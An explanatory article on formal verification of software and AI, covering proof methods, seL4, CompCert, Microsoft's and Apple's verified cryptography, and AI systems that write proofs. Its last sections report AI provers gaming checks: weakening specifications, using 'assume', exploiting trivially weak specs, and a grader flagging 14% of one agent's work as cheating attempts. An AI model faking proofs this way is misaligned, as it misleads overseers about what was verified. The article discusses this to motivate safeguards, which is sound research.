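# Formal verification and security protocols for AI systems: what they guarantee and what limits them

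## What a formal guarantee is and why AI has renewed interest in it

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input and situation the proof covers. A machine checks each step of the proof. The system is usually a computer program, though engineers also verify chip designs and communication protocols. The idea is decades old, but for most of that time people applied it to only a few kinds of software, including compilers, cryptographic code and the innermost parts of operating systems, because specialists wrote the proofs by hand and one proof could take them years. AI has made guarantees more valuable because it writes more software than people can review and finds exploitable flaws faster than people repair them. It also writes proofs, which reduces the work specialists have to do.

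### From a requirement to a checked proof

Consider a very small task, finding the midpoint of two whole numbers. Programs do this constantly when they search a sorted list, and the obvious code adds the two numbers and halves the sum. To verify it, an engineer first needs a specification, which is the precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. Here is one: for all whole numbers a and b with 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 2,147,483,647, the result m satisfies a ≤ m ≤ b. (The upper limit is the largest number that fits in a standard 32-bit signed integer.)

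A tester runs the code on some inputs and checks the answers. The pair 4 and 10 gives 7, and every pair of numbers below one billion also gives the right answer. But if a and b are both 2,000,000,000, the sum does not fit in 32 bits. On most machines it wraps round to a negative number, and the code returns −147,483,648. Testing every pair is impractical because there are about 2.3 billion billion of them, which would take 73 years at a billion pairs a second. For programs that read files, exhaustive testing is impossible at any speed, since a file of only 100 bytes has more than 10^240 possible contents. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program many semi-random inputs, finds many bugs but tests only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

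In a proof, a and b stay arbitrary and the reasoning starts from the program's text. An attempt to prove the obvious code correct fails at the addition, because nothing guarantees that the sum fits, and this failure exposes the bug. Suppose the programmer instead computes a + (b − a)/2, rounding the half down. Then b − a lies between 0 and b, so it fits. Half of it, rounded down, lies between 0 and b − a, so adding a gives a number between a and b. This argument covers all 2.3 billion billion cases.

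In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the software researcher Alperen Keles (2026) says that verification makes "forall" claims and testing makes "exists" claims. In his view, a bug report is a limited claim that anyone can confirm by running the program. A claim about all inputs is much stronger, but a mistake in any of its foundations can invalidate it.

Proofs about real programs run to thousands or millions of lines, too many to trust a human reader to check. Engineers write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq, whose core is a small proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. This works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2025) says in *Provably Safe AI* that 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof.

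This is also why proof suits AI systems that make mistakes. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model can invent nonsense while looking for a proof without doing harm, because the checker rejects the nonsense and the model has to try again. Anthropic's AI model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. A mathematician can rely on the result without reading those lines if she reads the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, and trusts the checker.

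### What a proof rests on

She must still rely on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. For the midpoint program, this includes the specification, which is weak because a program that always returned the lower bound a would satisfy a ≤ m ≤ b but be useless for searching. It also includes the model of the machine. If the proof treats integers as unlimited, as ordinary mathematics does, the faulty code passes but still fails on a real computer. The proof checker and the hardware are also part of the trusted base, since either could have faults. If the proof concerns the source code, so is the compiler that turns it into machine instructions.

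In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reduce the matter to two questions that no checker can answer: whether the model accurately represents the program, and whether the specification expresses what people want. Both work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of analysis. Their example is a queue shared by several processes. Before proving anything about it, an engineer has to decide which property matters (for example, that the queue never corrupts memory, or that items leave in the order they arrived), whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations another process can interrupt.

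Formal verification always leaves some things to trust. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists the specification, the checker, the hardware and the physical environment as things that may still need to be trusted, but argues that verification is worth having because it radically reduces their number. That seems right when the specification is much simpler than the program, but less obviously so for something like a web browser, whose full specification would itself be enormous.

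"Formally verified" is therefore an incomplete description. Keles wants people to say which properties of which system have been proved. One well-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C code. Its proof establishes functional correctness, which Tolmach and Klaus describe as the code doing exactly what its specification says for every input.

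The other result, from October 2026, concerns a narrower property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They start from 239 entry points, places in a program where a test or proof begins with the input treated as arbitrary. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A library could meet this guarantee and still return wrong answers. However, because the proofs concern the compiled code, the compiler is no longer part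 of the trusted base. Keles welcomes that, but notes that the models of the processor and of Linux are now part of it and need to be checked too.

### Three meanings of "verifying AI"

People use the phrase "verified AI" for quite different achievements. Take, for example, an AI system that balances supply and demand on a regional power grid. Someone might verify the ordinary software involved, including the operating system, the networking code and the control programs that the AI has written. Someone might try to verify the neural network that makes the decisions. Or they might try to prove something about the grid itself, namely that the system's actions will not black out a city.

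Ordinary software is the easiest to verify formally because a program's instructions have a definite meaning, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Proofs can now establish full functional correctness for some systems of around ten thousand lines, and narrower properties, such as freedom from crashes, for many existing libraries.

A neural network is harder to verify. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and no line of code corresponds to a decision. Mathematics can describe a network, which, as Nora Ammann observes in *Safeguarded AI*, is just a continuous function. But she concedes that it may not be tractable to find an explicit proof that a network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. Proofs today cover narrow numerical properties, mostly of small networks. Nobody has proved that a large language model is honest or harmless, which would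 first require specifying what those words mean.

Proving something about an AI system's effects requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification then describes outcomes. One of Ammann's examples is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened had the system done nothing. Such proofs are possible today for physical systems that engineers can describe with well-tested equations, but they hold only while the real system behaves as the equations predict. Ammann therefore wants monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs.

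Success with one of these does not carry over to the others. A verified operating system will correctly run a neural network that makes terrible decisions. DARPA, the American defence research agency, once had attackers try to break into vehicles running verified components, including a crewed helicopter running seL4, and Ammann reports that the components withstood the attacks. This was good evidence that intruders would struggle to take over the software, but the test did not assess whether the helicopter's flight plan was sensible.

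Tegmark proposes having the most powerful networks write ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets a human-written specification, and then running those programs instead of the networks. People would then have to verify the software rather than the network, which is harder to verify. How much this helps depends on how much of what a network can do will fit into such programs. Tegmark offers only a conjecture on this, that the share grows as networks become more intelligent.

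### Why protection against intruders belongs beside proof

A proof concerns one particular program or one particular set of weights. If an intruder changes the program after the checker has accepted it, the theorem is still true of the original version, but that version is no longer running. Ammann raises this problem for cases where one organisation relies on another's proof, as when a regulator relies on a company's safety case. Someone who did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it pertains to the system in question "and not some other system". That reason has to come from control over who can alter the files and a trustworthy way of showing what a machine is running, because mathematics alone cannot supply it.

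Stealing a model's weights gets around a guarantee in a different way, because the thief can run the model without the filters, monitoring or verified software that surrounded the original. For example, a developer might prove that its model can act on the outside world only through one carefully checked program, but the proof covers the developer's installation and not a copy that a thief runs elsewhere.

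Security measures also depend on formal verification, because most are themselves software with flaws. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had constructed an attack on the widely used credentials by which websites prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to put up a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors. The attack exploited a flaw, since patched, in the code that the encryption library wolfSSL uses to decide whether a credential is genuine. A proof that the library accepts only valid credentials could have ruled out this flaw, though a proof that it never misuses memory would not have.

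### The pressure behind the subject

Estimates of how much new code AI writes depend on the method of counting. Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, found that 21% of the 600 most recent public pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the hosting site GitHub in August 2026 carried a visible sign of an AI agent. The sample is small, and the figure is probably too low, since code copied from a chatbot leaves no such sign. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code from the code itself, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Their figure dates from around the end of 2024, so it is already old.

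Anthropic's (2026) public tally of the security flaws its models find in open-source software shows that far more flaws are found than fixed. By November 2, 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, some without outside review, and to its knowledge the maintainers had patched 629, about one in eight. Part of the gap is delay, because patches take time and many reports are recent. But the company also says that its reporting waits on human reviewers, so the number of reported flaws understates what the models have found.

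Attackers are exploiting software flaws sooner, often before a patch exists. The security firm Mandiant measures the time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw it fixes, and *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) compares its figures across years. Among flaws that were exploited, the typical attack came 63 days after the patch in 2018–19, 5 days after it in 2023, and an estimated 7 days before it in 2025. Most of this drop happened before AI models were much good at exploiting flaws, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. Faster patching is welcome, but it comes too late for a typical exploited flaw, which strengthens the case for a method that rules out whole classes of flaws in advance.

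Several organisations and researchers want to push that method much further, though others dispute how high a priority it deserves. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Ammann directs at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is building open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce verified software and models, first for cybersecurity. Galois, an American formal methods company, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that defenders lose any race to find bugs, and that AI should help prove critical components correct before anyone deploys them. Tegmark hopes that programs with proofs will give people the benefits of very powerful AI without handing control to the networks that wrote them. In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (2025), Evan Miyazono argues for wider use of specifications and proofs as AI-generated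 code multiplies, and expects AI to make up for the shortage of people who can write them.

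## How proofs about software are built

A proof about a program starts with two conditions for each function (a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result). The precondition must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition must be true when it finishes. Anyone who calls the function must prove that the precondition holds at that point, and can then rely on the postcondition. According to the guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the verifier checks a call using only these conditions, not the code inside the called function. This splits a large proof into many small ones and lets a programmer rewrite a function without redoing the proofs about its callers, as long as the conditions stay the same.

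### Binary search and its loop invariant

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle item and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. Here is one version, for a list a of n items, in which division rounds down:

```
lo = 0
hi = n - 1
while lo ≠ hi:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2
    if a[mid] < key:
        lo = mid + 1
    else:
        hi = mid
return lo
```

The precondition is that the list is sorted (a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever 0 ≤ i ≤ j < n) and contains key. The postcondition is that the returned position r satisfies 0 ≤ r < n and a[r] = key.

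The loop is the difficult part because the number of passes depends on the input, so a proof cannot follow the code from top to bottom. The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. Here the invariant is that key occurs at some position from lo to hi. The LEAP course page at Chapman University lists three things to prove about an invariant: the precondition implies it, each pass preserves it, and it implies the postcondition when the loop ends.

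The first and last are easy here. At the start, lo and hi span the whole list, which contains key by the precondition. At the end, lo = hi, so only one position is left and key must be there.

For a pass in the middle of the loop, suppose key is at position p. If a[mid] < key, then p is at least mid + 1, because the list is sorted and nothing at or before mid is larger than a[mid]. The code can therefore safely set lo to mid + 1. If a[mid] ≥ key, the code sets hi to mid, which is safe when p ≤ mid. If p > mid, the sorted order means a[mid] ≤ a[p] = key, so a[mid] equals key and mid is also a valid position for key.

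This shows that any answer the program returns is correct, but not that the program returns one. Proving that it does requires a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever. The gap hi − lo works if lo ≤ mid < hi, which holds for whole numbers whenever lo < hi.

### Handing the obligations to a solver

A verification tool turns the code and its conditions into proof obligations, which are formulas that must hold for all values of the variables. The obligations for the search include the three facts about the invariant, the fact that the gap shrinks, and the fact that mid is a valid position whenever the program reads a[mid].

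Dafny and Verus (a verifier for the Rust language) pass these formulas to an SMT solver, a program that automatically checks whether logical and arithmetical formulas can be satisfied. The solver looks for values that would make the obligation false. Any it finds are a counterexample, and if it proves that none exist, the obligation holds. It can also stop without an answer.

In *Example*, a page of the Verus manual, the solver proves a version of binary search correct with no further help once the programmer has written the conditions and the invariant. But if the programmer instead defines "sorted" as a[i] ≤ a[i + 1] for neighbouring items, which is mathematically equivalent, the solver loops until it hits its resource limit. Binary search compares items that are far apart, and extending the ordering from neighbours to distant items takes a separate proof by induction.

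A failed proof may mean that the program is wrong, that the specification is wrong, or that the solver needs a hint. The Dafny blog describes a correct program that finds the integer square root of N by counting r upwards. Verification fails until the programmer adds the invariant r² ≤ N.

### The same proof on a 32-bit machine

The argument above holds for integers of unlimited size, but the search computes mid with the same faulty line as the earlier midpoint program. If the variables are 32-bit signed integers, with lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, their sum of 3,500,000,000 exceeds the limit of 2,147,483,647 and wraps round. As a result, mid becomes −397,483,648, which is not a position in the list. The proof relied on lo ≤ mid, which is no longer true.

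Experts missed this bug for a long time. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reports that Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained it in a program that Bentley had proved correct and tested. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard library, where it sat for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The bug appears only with lists of about a billion items or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley was writing.

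A corrected proof has to account for possible overflow in each arithmetic operation. The precondition now includes n ≤ 2,147,483,647, so that every position fits in a variable, and the invariant includes 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi < n. The code computes mid with the corrected formula, lo + (hi − lo)/2, which stays between lo and hi without overflowing. When lo < hi, the search also needs mid to be strictly less than hi, which is true because half of a positive whole number, rounded down, is smaller than the number itself. So mid + 1 fits in a variable too.

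For the values above, mid is 1,750,000,000, which is correct. A programmer could instead keep the old line and strengthen the precondition to n ≤ 2^30, about 1.07 billion, since lo + hi is then at most 2^31 − 2. That theorem is also true, but it doesn't cover longer lists.

Whether a tool catches the bug depends on how it models integers. *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, by Marché and Filliâtre, gives a C version with the faulty line, and the tool they use generates an obligation about the sum that it cannot prove. Gobra's *Overflow Checking* reports that this Go verifier flags the faulty line when the user turns on overflow checking, and accepts the corrected one. SBV, a library that uses SMT solvers, returns a counterexample in which lo and hi are both 2,147,483,647 and the midpoint comes out as −1.

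Bloch concludes that programmers must test their code even when they have proved it correct. A machine-checked proof over 32-bit integers would have caught this bug, so his example is mainly evidence against proofs about idealised programs. His advice still applies, because every proof idealises something.

### Proof assistants and refinement

SMT solvers work best on many small obligations. Leonardo de Moura created Z3, the solver that Dafny uses, and started the proof assistant Lean in 2013. According to a talk by the nonprofit that develops Lean, he started it because solver-based proofs of whole programs had been too brittle, breaking after minor edits to the code.

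In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the author works on one goal at a time with commands called tactics, which either reduce the goal to simpler ones or prove it. The small proof checker then checks the resulting proof, so nobody has to trust the tactics. The language can express nearly any mathematics, but the author has to supply much more of the argument. The two approaches are now converging. Lean's grind tactic, for example, works much like an SMT solver but produces a proof for the checker.

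Large systems also need a way to connect a short abstract description to long, optimised code. The standard method is refinement. A program refines a more abstract description if the description allows everything the program can do. To prove this, an engineer defines which abstract state each concrete state represents, then shows that whenever the code takes a step, the new concrete state represents an abstract state that the description permits next. By induction, this covers runs of any length. Refinements can also be chained, so if the machine code refines the C code and the C code refines the specification, then the machine code refines the specification.

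The published standard for SHA-3, a hash function that condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint, defines it as a single calculation from the whole input to the whole output. Real programs receive the input in pieces and keep a running state of 25 numbers and a few counters. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) connect the two using a record of every byte received so far, which exists only in the proof. They show that after each call the running state matches the standard's calculation on the recorded bytes.

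### What hand-made proofs achieved and cost

The microkernel seL4 is the best-known case of refinement. The developers of seL4 prove four kinds of theorem, though not for every processor and configuration:

- **Functional correctness.** The C code behaves exactly as the specification describes and does nothing else.
- **Binary correctness.** The machine code correctly implements that C code, so the compiler drops out of the trusted base.
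- **Security.** An application cannot change another's data without authorisation, interfere with its access to resources, or learn its information.
- **Initialisation.** The system starts up with the access rights that its designers described.

The security theorem depends on how designers configure the system. If they give two components write access to each other's memory, the kernel will correctly allow each to corrupt the other.

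seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a fairly short list of assumptions. The proofs assume that the hardware, the cache management, about 340 lines of assembly code (in the ARM version) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that no device overwrites the kernel by accessing memory directly. The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels, through which one program learns something about another from how long operations take.

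The developers report no functional correctness defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they finished the proof in 2009. They have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the same kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. These are the developers' own figures, but the comparison is useful because both kinds of code come from the same project and have had years of testing and use.

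According to Kleppmann, verifying 8,700 lines of C had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof as of 2009, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. Most of the work went into invariants. A kernel has many of them, such as rules about which objects may refer to which, and every operation has to preserve them all. Lin's summary of the project says that preserving invariants took 80% of the refinement effort.

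CompCert is a C compiler whose translation into machine code is proved correct in Rocq. If it successfully compiles a C program, and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined (such as reading past the end of an array), the machine code behaves in a way that the C program allows. A bug in the program's logic therefore carries over into the machine code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

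Independent testing provides good evidence that the CompCert proof was worth having. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which the seL4 developers quote, tested compilers on randomly generated programs. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which it found no case of wrong output code, after about six years of processor time on CompCert.

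DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran the vehicle attack tests that Ammann describes. In the helicopter test, the attackers began with access to one part of the onboard computer but failed to reach the flight controls from there. seL4's security theorem addresses this situation, but no theorem covered the whole helicopter. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a theorem, since other attackers with more time might have succeeded. But it did test the theorem's assumptions about things such as the hardware and the way engineers had divided up the system.

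### From Rust to Lean: Microsoft's SymCrypt

The teams behind seL4 and CompCert wrote their systems with proof in mind, but companies mostly want proofs about code that their own engineers write and keep changing. Microsoft is attempting such proofs for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. Its engineers are gradually moving the library from C to Rust, whose compiler tracks which part of a program may change each piece of data. This rules out many memory errors. It also makes proofs easier, because nobody has to consider whether two parts of the program might unexpectedly change the same memory.

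The tool Charon extracts an intermediate form of the program from the Rust compiler, and a second tool, Aeneas, translates it into Lean. A Rust function that changes a list in place becomes a Lean function that takes one list and returns another. The proofs are about the Lean version, and the engineers' Rust code stays almost unchanged.

Ho and colleagues illustrate this with a small function that finds the remainder when x is divided by 3,329, for any x below 6,658, without a slow division. It multiplies x by 1,290,168, divides by 2^32 (which is fast in binary) and rounds down to get a quotient of 0 or 1. It then subtracts 3,329 times the quotient from x. If x is 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the remainder is 1,671.

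In the Lean version, each operation that could overflow returns either a number or a failure. The theorem is that for every x below 6,658 the function succeeds and returns the correct remainder. After Lean has stepped through the code, three facts remain to be proved: the second multiplication does not overflow, the subtraction does not go below zero, and the result is the remainder. A tactic proves all three automatically. An engineer working this way cannot overlook an overflow as Bentley did, because the theorem cannot be proved until every failure is ruled out.

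The route is also in use outside Microsoft. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, applied it to cryptographic code for an Ethereum Foundation project. They still had to find the loop invariants by hand.

The SymCrypt team writes its specifications by translating public standards into Lean, as nearly line by line as possible so that reviewers can compare the two. It then runs the Lean version on official test cases. One of these standards, ML-KEM, lets two parties agree on a secret key and should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its core specification is 308 lines of Lean, the Rust code is 2,349 lines, and the proofs are 25,389 lines, most of them written by AI agents. Reviewers have to read the specification and the main theorems, but not the proofs.

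One of the main theorems concerns the function that recovers the shared secret from an encrypted message. Given a properly formed key, the function always finishes without crashing. If it returns success, the secret is the one that the standard specifies. If it returns a bad-argument error, the message or the buffer for the secret had the wrong length. The only other error it can return is that memory ran out.

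Proving that the function always finishes took some ingenuity. ML-KEM fills a table with numbers below 3,329 by drawing candidates from a stream of SHA-3 output and discarding those that are too large, and nothing obvious stops it from discarding candidates forever. The proof relies on the fact that SHA-3's scrambling step is reversible and acts on finitely many states, so repeating it must eventually lead back to the starting state. That state contains stretches of zeros, and zero is an acceptable candidate, so the function must eventually fill the table, though in principle this could take an extremely long time.

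Proof work on SymCrypt also turned up bugs. In FrodoKEM, an experimental alternative to ML-KEM, a function that tests whether two lists are equal shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16. It gave the right answer for lists whose items differed only in their low eight bits, but it could return "equal" for some larger differences. This was dangerous because it could make the program return a value that depended on a secret. In SHA-3, the attempted proof exposed a bug that produced wrong output bytes when a program requested output in several pieces, but the SymCrypt team had found it independently by testing.

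According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, test versions of Windows already use the verified ML-KEM and SHA-3 code. Ho and colleagues have also verified several other algorithms that SymCrypt does not yet distribute. All these proofs assume that the Rust compiler, Charon and Aeneas are correct. They also rely on hand-written models of some processor instructions, and the team has tested most of these models against real processors.

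### Apple's corecrypto

In May 2026, Apple published proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two algorithms in corecrypto, the cryptographic library on its more than 2.5 billion active devices. ML-DSA is a digital signature standard that, like ML-KEM, should resist quantum computers. Apple's code is in C, with the most performance-sensitive parts hand-written in ARM64 assembly, so its engineers needed a different method.

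The engineers first rewrite the C code by hand in Cryptol, a specification language for cryptography, and use the tool SAW to prove that the two versions match. A translator then converts the Cryptol version for use in the proof assistant Isabelle, where the engineers prove that it agrees with the published standard. Galois' *Announcing Isabelle support for SAW* explains that SAW and Cryptol are easy to use but limited in what they can prove automatically, while Isabelle is far more expressive but harder to learn. The proof took more than 50,000 steps. For the assembly code, the engineers prove each routine equivalent to the C routine it replaces, which is much easier than relating it directly to the standard.

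The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could have produced wrong output in rare cases. Apple says conventional testing would not have caught it, which is plausible for an error that depends on rare intermediate values. But testing can find subtle errors too, as it did with SymCrypt's SHA-3 bug.

Apple's proofs assume that the C compiler is correct. SAW could not handle every possible message length in ML-DSA, so the engineers verified the core routine that processes one block of a message at a time and relied on testing for the remaining cases.

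Both companies also rely on testing, not proof, to catch timing leaks. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring how long a program takes, and a proof that the outputs are correct does not rule this out. Engineers at both companies write code whose running time should not depend on secrets. Microsoft checks the compiled programs with specialised fuzzing and analysis of possible execution paths, while Apple uses simulation tools among its other tests. Ho and colleagues note that researchers have proved resistance to timing attacks for code in Jasmin, a language designed for verified cryptography. That approach requires writing the code in Jasmin, and Microsoft wanted proofs about the Rust its engineers already write.

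## How AI systems write proofs about programs

AI agents wrote most of the ML-KEM proofs in SymCrypt. In systems of this kind, a language model writes a proof, and a checker accepts it or returns an error message. After an error, the model revises the proof, and the process repeats until the checker accepts a proof or the system runs out of time or attempts.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a Dafny function to show why revision is needed. The function searches a list a of n items from the start and returns the first position i that holds the value x, or n if x does not occur. The specification requires 0 ≤ i ≤ n, a[i] = x whenever i < n, and no x before position i. Suppose a model first proposes the loop invariant 0 ≤ i < n. Dafny rejects it because i equals n once the loop has passed every item. The model changes the invariant to 0 ≤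 i ≤ n, but Dafny reports that it cannot prove that no x occurs before position i. The model then adds a second invariant, that none of the first i items equals x, and the proof succeeds.

The first invariant was false, but it only wasted time, as Kleppmann argued such mistakes do. This is true only if the specification stays fixed and the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof.

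A model that can edit the whole file can break the second condition. It might weaken a postcondition until the postcondition is trivially true, or add a precondition that the list is empty. It might also use a command such as Dafny's "assume", which makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that guards against this by freezing the file up to and including the theorem's statement, so that the model can change only the proof. A separate program then checks that the finished proof has no gaps and uses only approved axioms.

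### What the AI system has to write

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, differ in how much they give the AI system. Some provide a program and its specification and require only a proof, which matches the situation of a company that wants guarantees about code it already runs. Others provide only the specification, so the system writes both the program and the proof and can choose a program that is easy to prove correct. A few provide only a description in ordinary language, so the system has to write the specification too.

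*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 specifications and tested how often language models could write a program to meet a specification and prove that it did. Each of the nine models had a few attempts at each task, usually five, and received the error messages after each failure. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language succeeded on 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

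AI models have also been tested on the easier job of proving existing programs correct, using 782 Dafny programs from an older benchmark, DafnyBench. The best model in June 2024 proved 68% of them. In 2025 the best single model proved 89%, and 96% were proved by at least one of the models tested.

Dafny's advantage comes partly from its SMT solver, since in Lean the model has to write out more of the proof. Verus also uses a solver, but its programs use Rust's fixed-size integers, so the model must prove that they don't overflow. Dafny avoids this by default because its integers have no size limit.

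The test conditions also lowered Lean's results. Bursuc and colleagues note that a person writing Lean constantly sees what remains to be proved, whereas their models saw it only five times per task. They also suspect that the models had trained on much more Lean mathematics than Lean proofs about programs. One group of 603 Lean tasks used a feature so new that the models solved only 7.6% of them. Without that group, the Lean success rate would have been about 33%.

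### Splitting a goal into lemmas

A proof about a whole program is often too long for a model to write in one go, so *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first breaks the goal into lemmas, smaller theorems that together imply it. The system takes a Lean program with its precondition and postcondition and produces a Lean proof. Its language model has 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

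One of their examples is a function that receives a list in which one number appears once and every other number appears twice, and returns the number that appears once. The system works on such a goal in four steps:

1. The model proposes lemmas, along with a proof that the goal follows from them. Lean checks that proof.
2. A testing tool tries each lemma on random inputs and discards the whole proposal if it finds a counterexample. This matters because a false lemma can imply the goal very easily, but nobody could ever prove the lemma.
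3. The system scores the proposal by how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal, counting the logical and program operators in each. The example goal has 18 operators and its two lemmas have 7 and 8. If only the larger lemma counted, the score would be 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. The real formula gives the smaller lemma some weight too, so the score is a little lower.
4. The system splits the most complex remaining lemma in the same way, until it reaches a limit. The model then proves the lemmas that are left, using Lean's error messages to revise each attempt.

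It proved 62.0% of 427 tasks from three Lean benchmarks, with average proof lengths of 130 to 167 lines. The best competing prover reached 23.8%, but Li and colleagues did not give the systems equal computing power. A more informative comparison tested an existing open model, GPT-OSS-120B, which improved from 20.1% to 44.9% on one of the benchmarks when it used this splitting procedure with no extra training.

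The system most often goes wrong when splitting a goal into lemmas. Lean rejected between 45% and 59% of the proposed splits, depending on the benchmark, because the proof that the lemmas implied the goal did not work. The system also handles only one procedure at a time. Some of its failures were unavoidable because random tests showed that the program did not meet its specification in 47 of the 427 tasks. The system proved about 70% of the remaining 380.

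### Training with the verifier as judge

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A verifier can score programs without human labels, and its checks cover all inputs. However, it only passes or fails a program, and nearly every attempt fails at first. A proof that is one step short therefore gets the same zero as a program that does not compile.

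Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit for the share of proof obligations that the verifier accepts. They fix the list of obligations before the model starts, so a model gains nothing by adding an invariant that is trivially true. Bonuses and penalties then put the attempts in order:

| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
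| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

The model receives a specification and returns a program with its proof, and it can run the verifier up to 20 times as it works. A second model, trained only to write invariants and other hints, improves the first model's submissions. The success rate on held-out DafnyBench tasks rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Most of this gain came from giving partial credit during training, since otherwise identical training with a pass-or-fail score reached only 71.0%.

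A second set of tasks came from real problems reported in Python projects. The success rate on these tasks rose from 56.3% to 100%, but the proofs were about a separate Python model of the required behaviour, not the project's own code. When the system also had to repair the project, 72.5% of its repairs passed the project's tests.

This method depends on good specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a small model on Dafny tasks and saw its average score on unseen tasks rise from 0.022 to 0.581. Some of the gain came from the model exploiting specifications so weak that returning zero satisfied them. Penalties for altering the specification do not prevent this, because the model left the specification unchanged. When Tan filtered out the weak tasks and let the model revise its attempts, the rise was smaller,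 from 9.7% to 31.1%.

### Agents working on whole repositories

Real software is spread over many files, and a change in one can invalidate proofs in another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark by translating 43 software repositories (complete projects with all their files) into Lean. Together, the repositories have 2,705 specifications. One, for a small banking example, requires a new account to have a balance of zero. An agent has 90 minutes to edit files and run Lean, and it succeeds only if it proves every specification in the repository.

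The strongest agent, which used GPT-5.5, completed 27 of the 43 repositories when it wrote both the code and the proofs, and 25 when it had to prove code it was given. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8 and 10 on the same two tasks, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. Newer models have since replaced both, so the counts are probably out of date.

GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Those it missed tended to come in clusters that depended on the same missing invariant, and nine of its 16 unfinished repositories had more than ten specifications left to prove. The successful runs built libraries of lemmas that many proofs shared. Ye and colleagues measured how long a chain of lemmas each specification needed in one of GPT-5.5's complete solutions, then checked how often the other runs proved it. When writing both code and proofs, the other runs proved 83.9%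 of the specifications that needed no lemmas, but only 50.6% of those that needed a chain of four or more. The grader also rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unproved specifications as attempts to cheat, so the safeguards against altered tasks are necessary in practice.

A large repository also makes it hard to find the relevant definitions. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 Lean theorems from 23 repositories. Gemini 3 Pro proved 34.8% of them when given as much of the repository as it could read, and 41.0% when given only the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used. Finding the right material therefore explains only a small part of the difficulty. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialised in Lean mathematics, proved under 6% either way.

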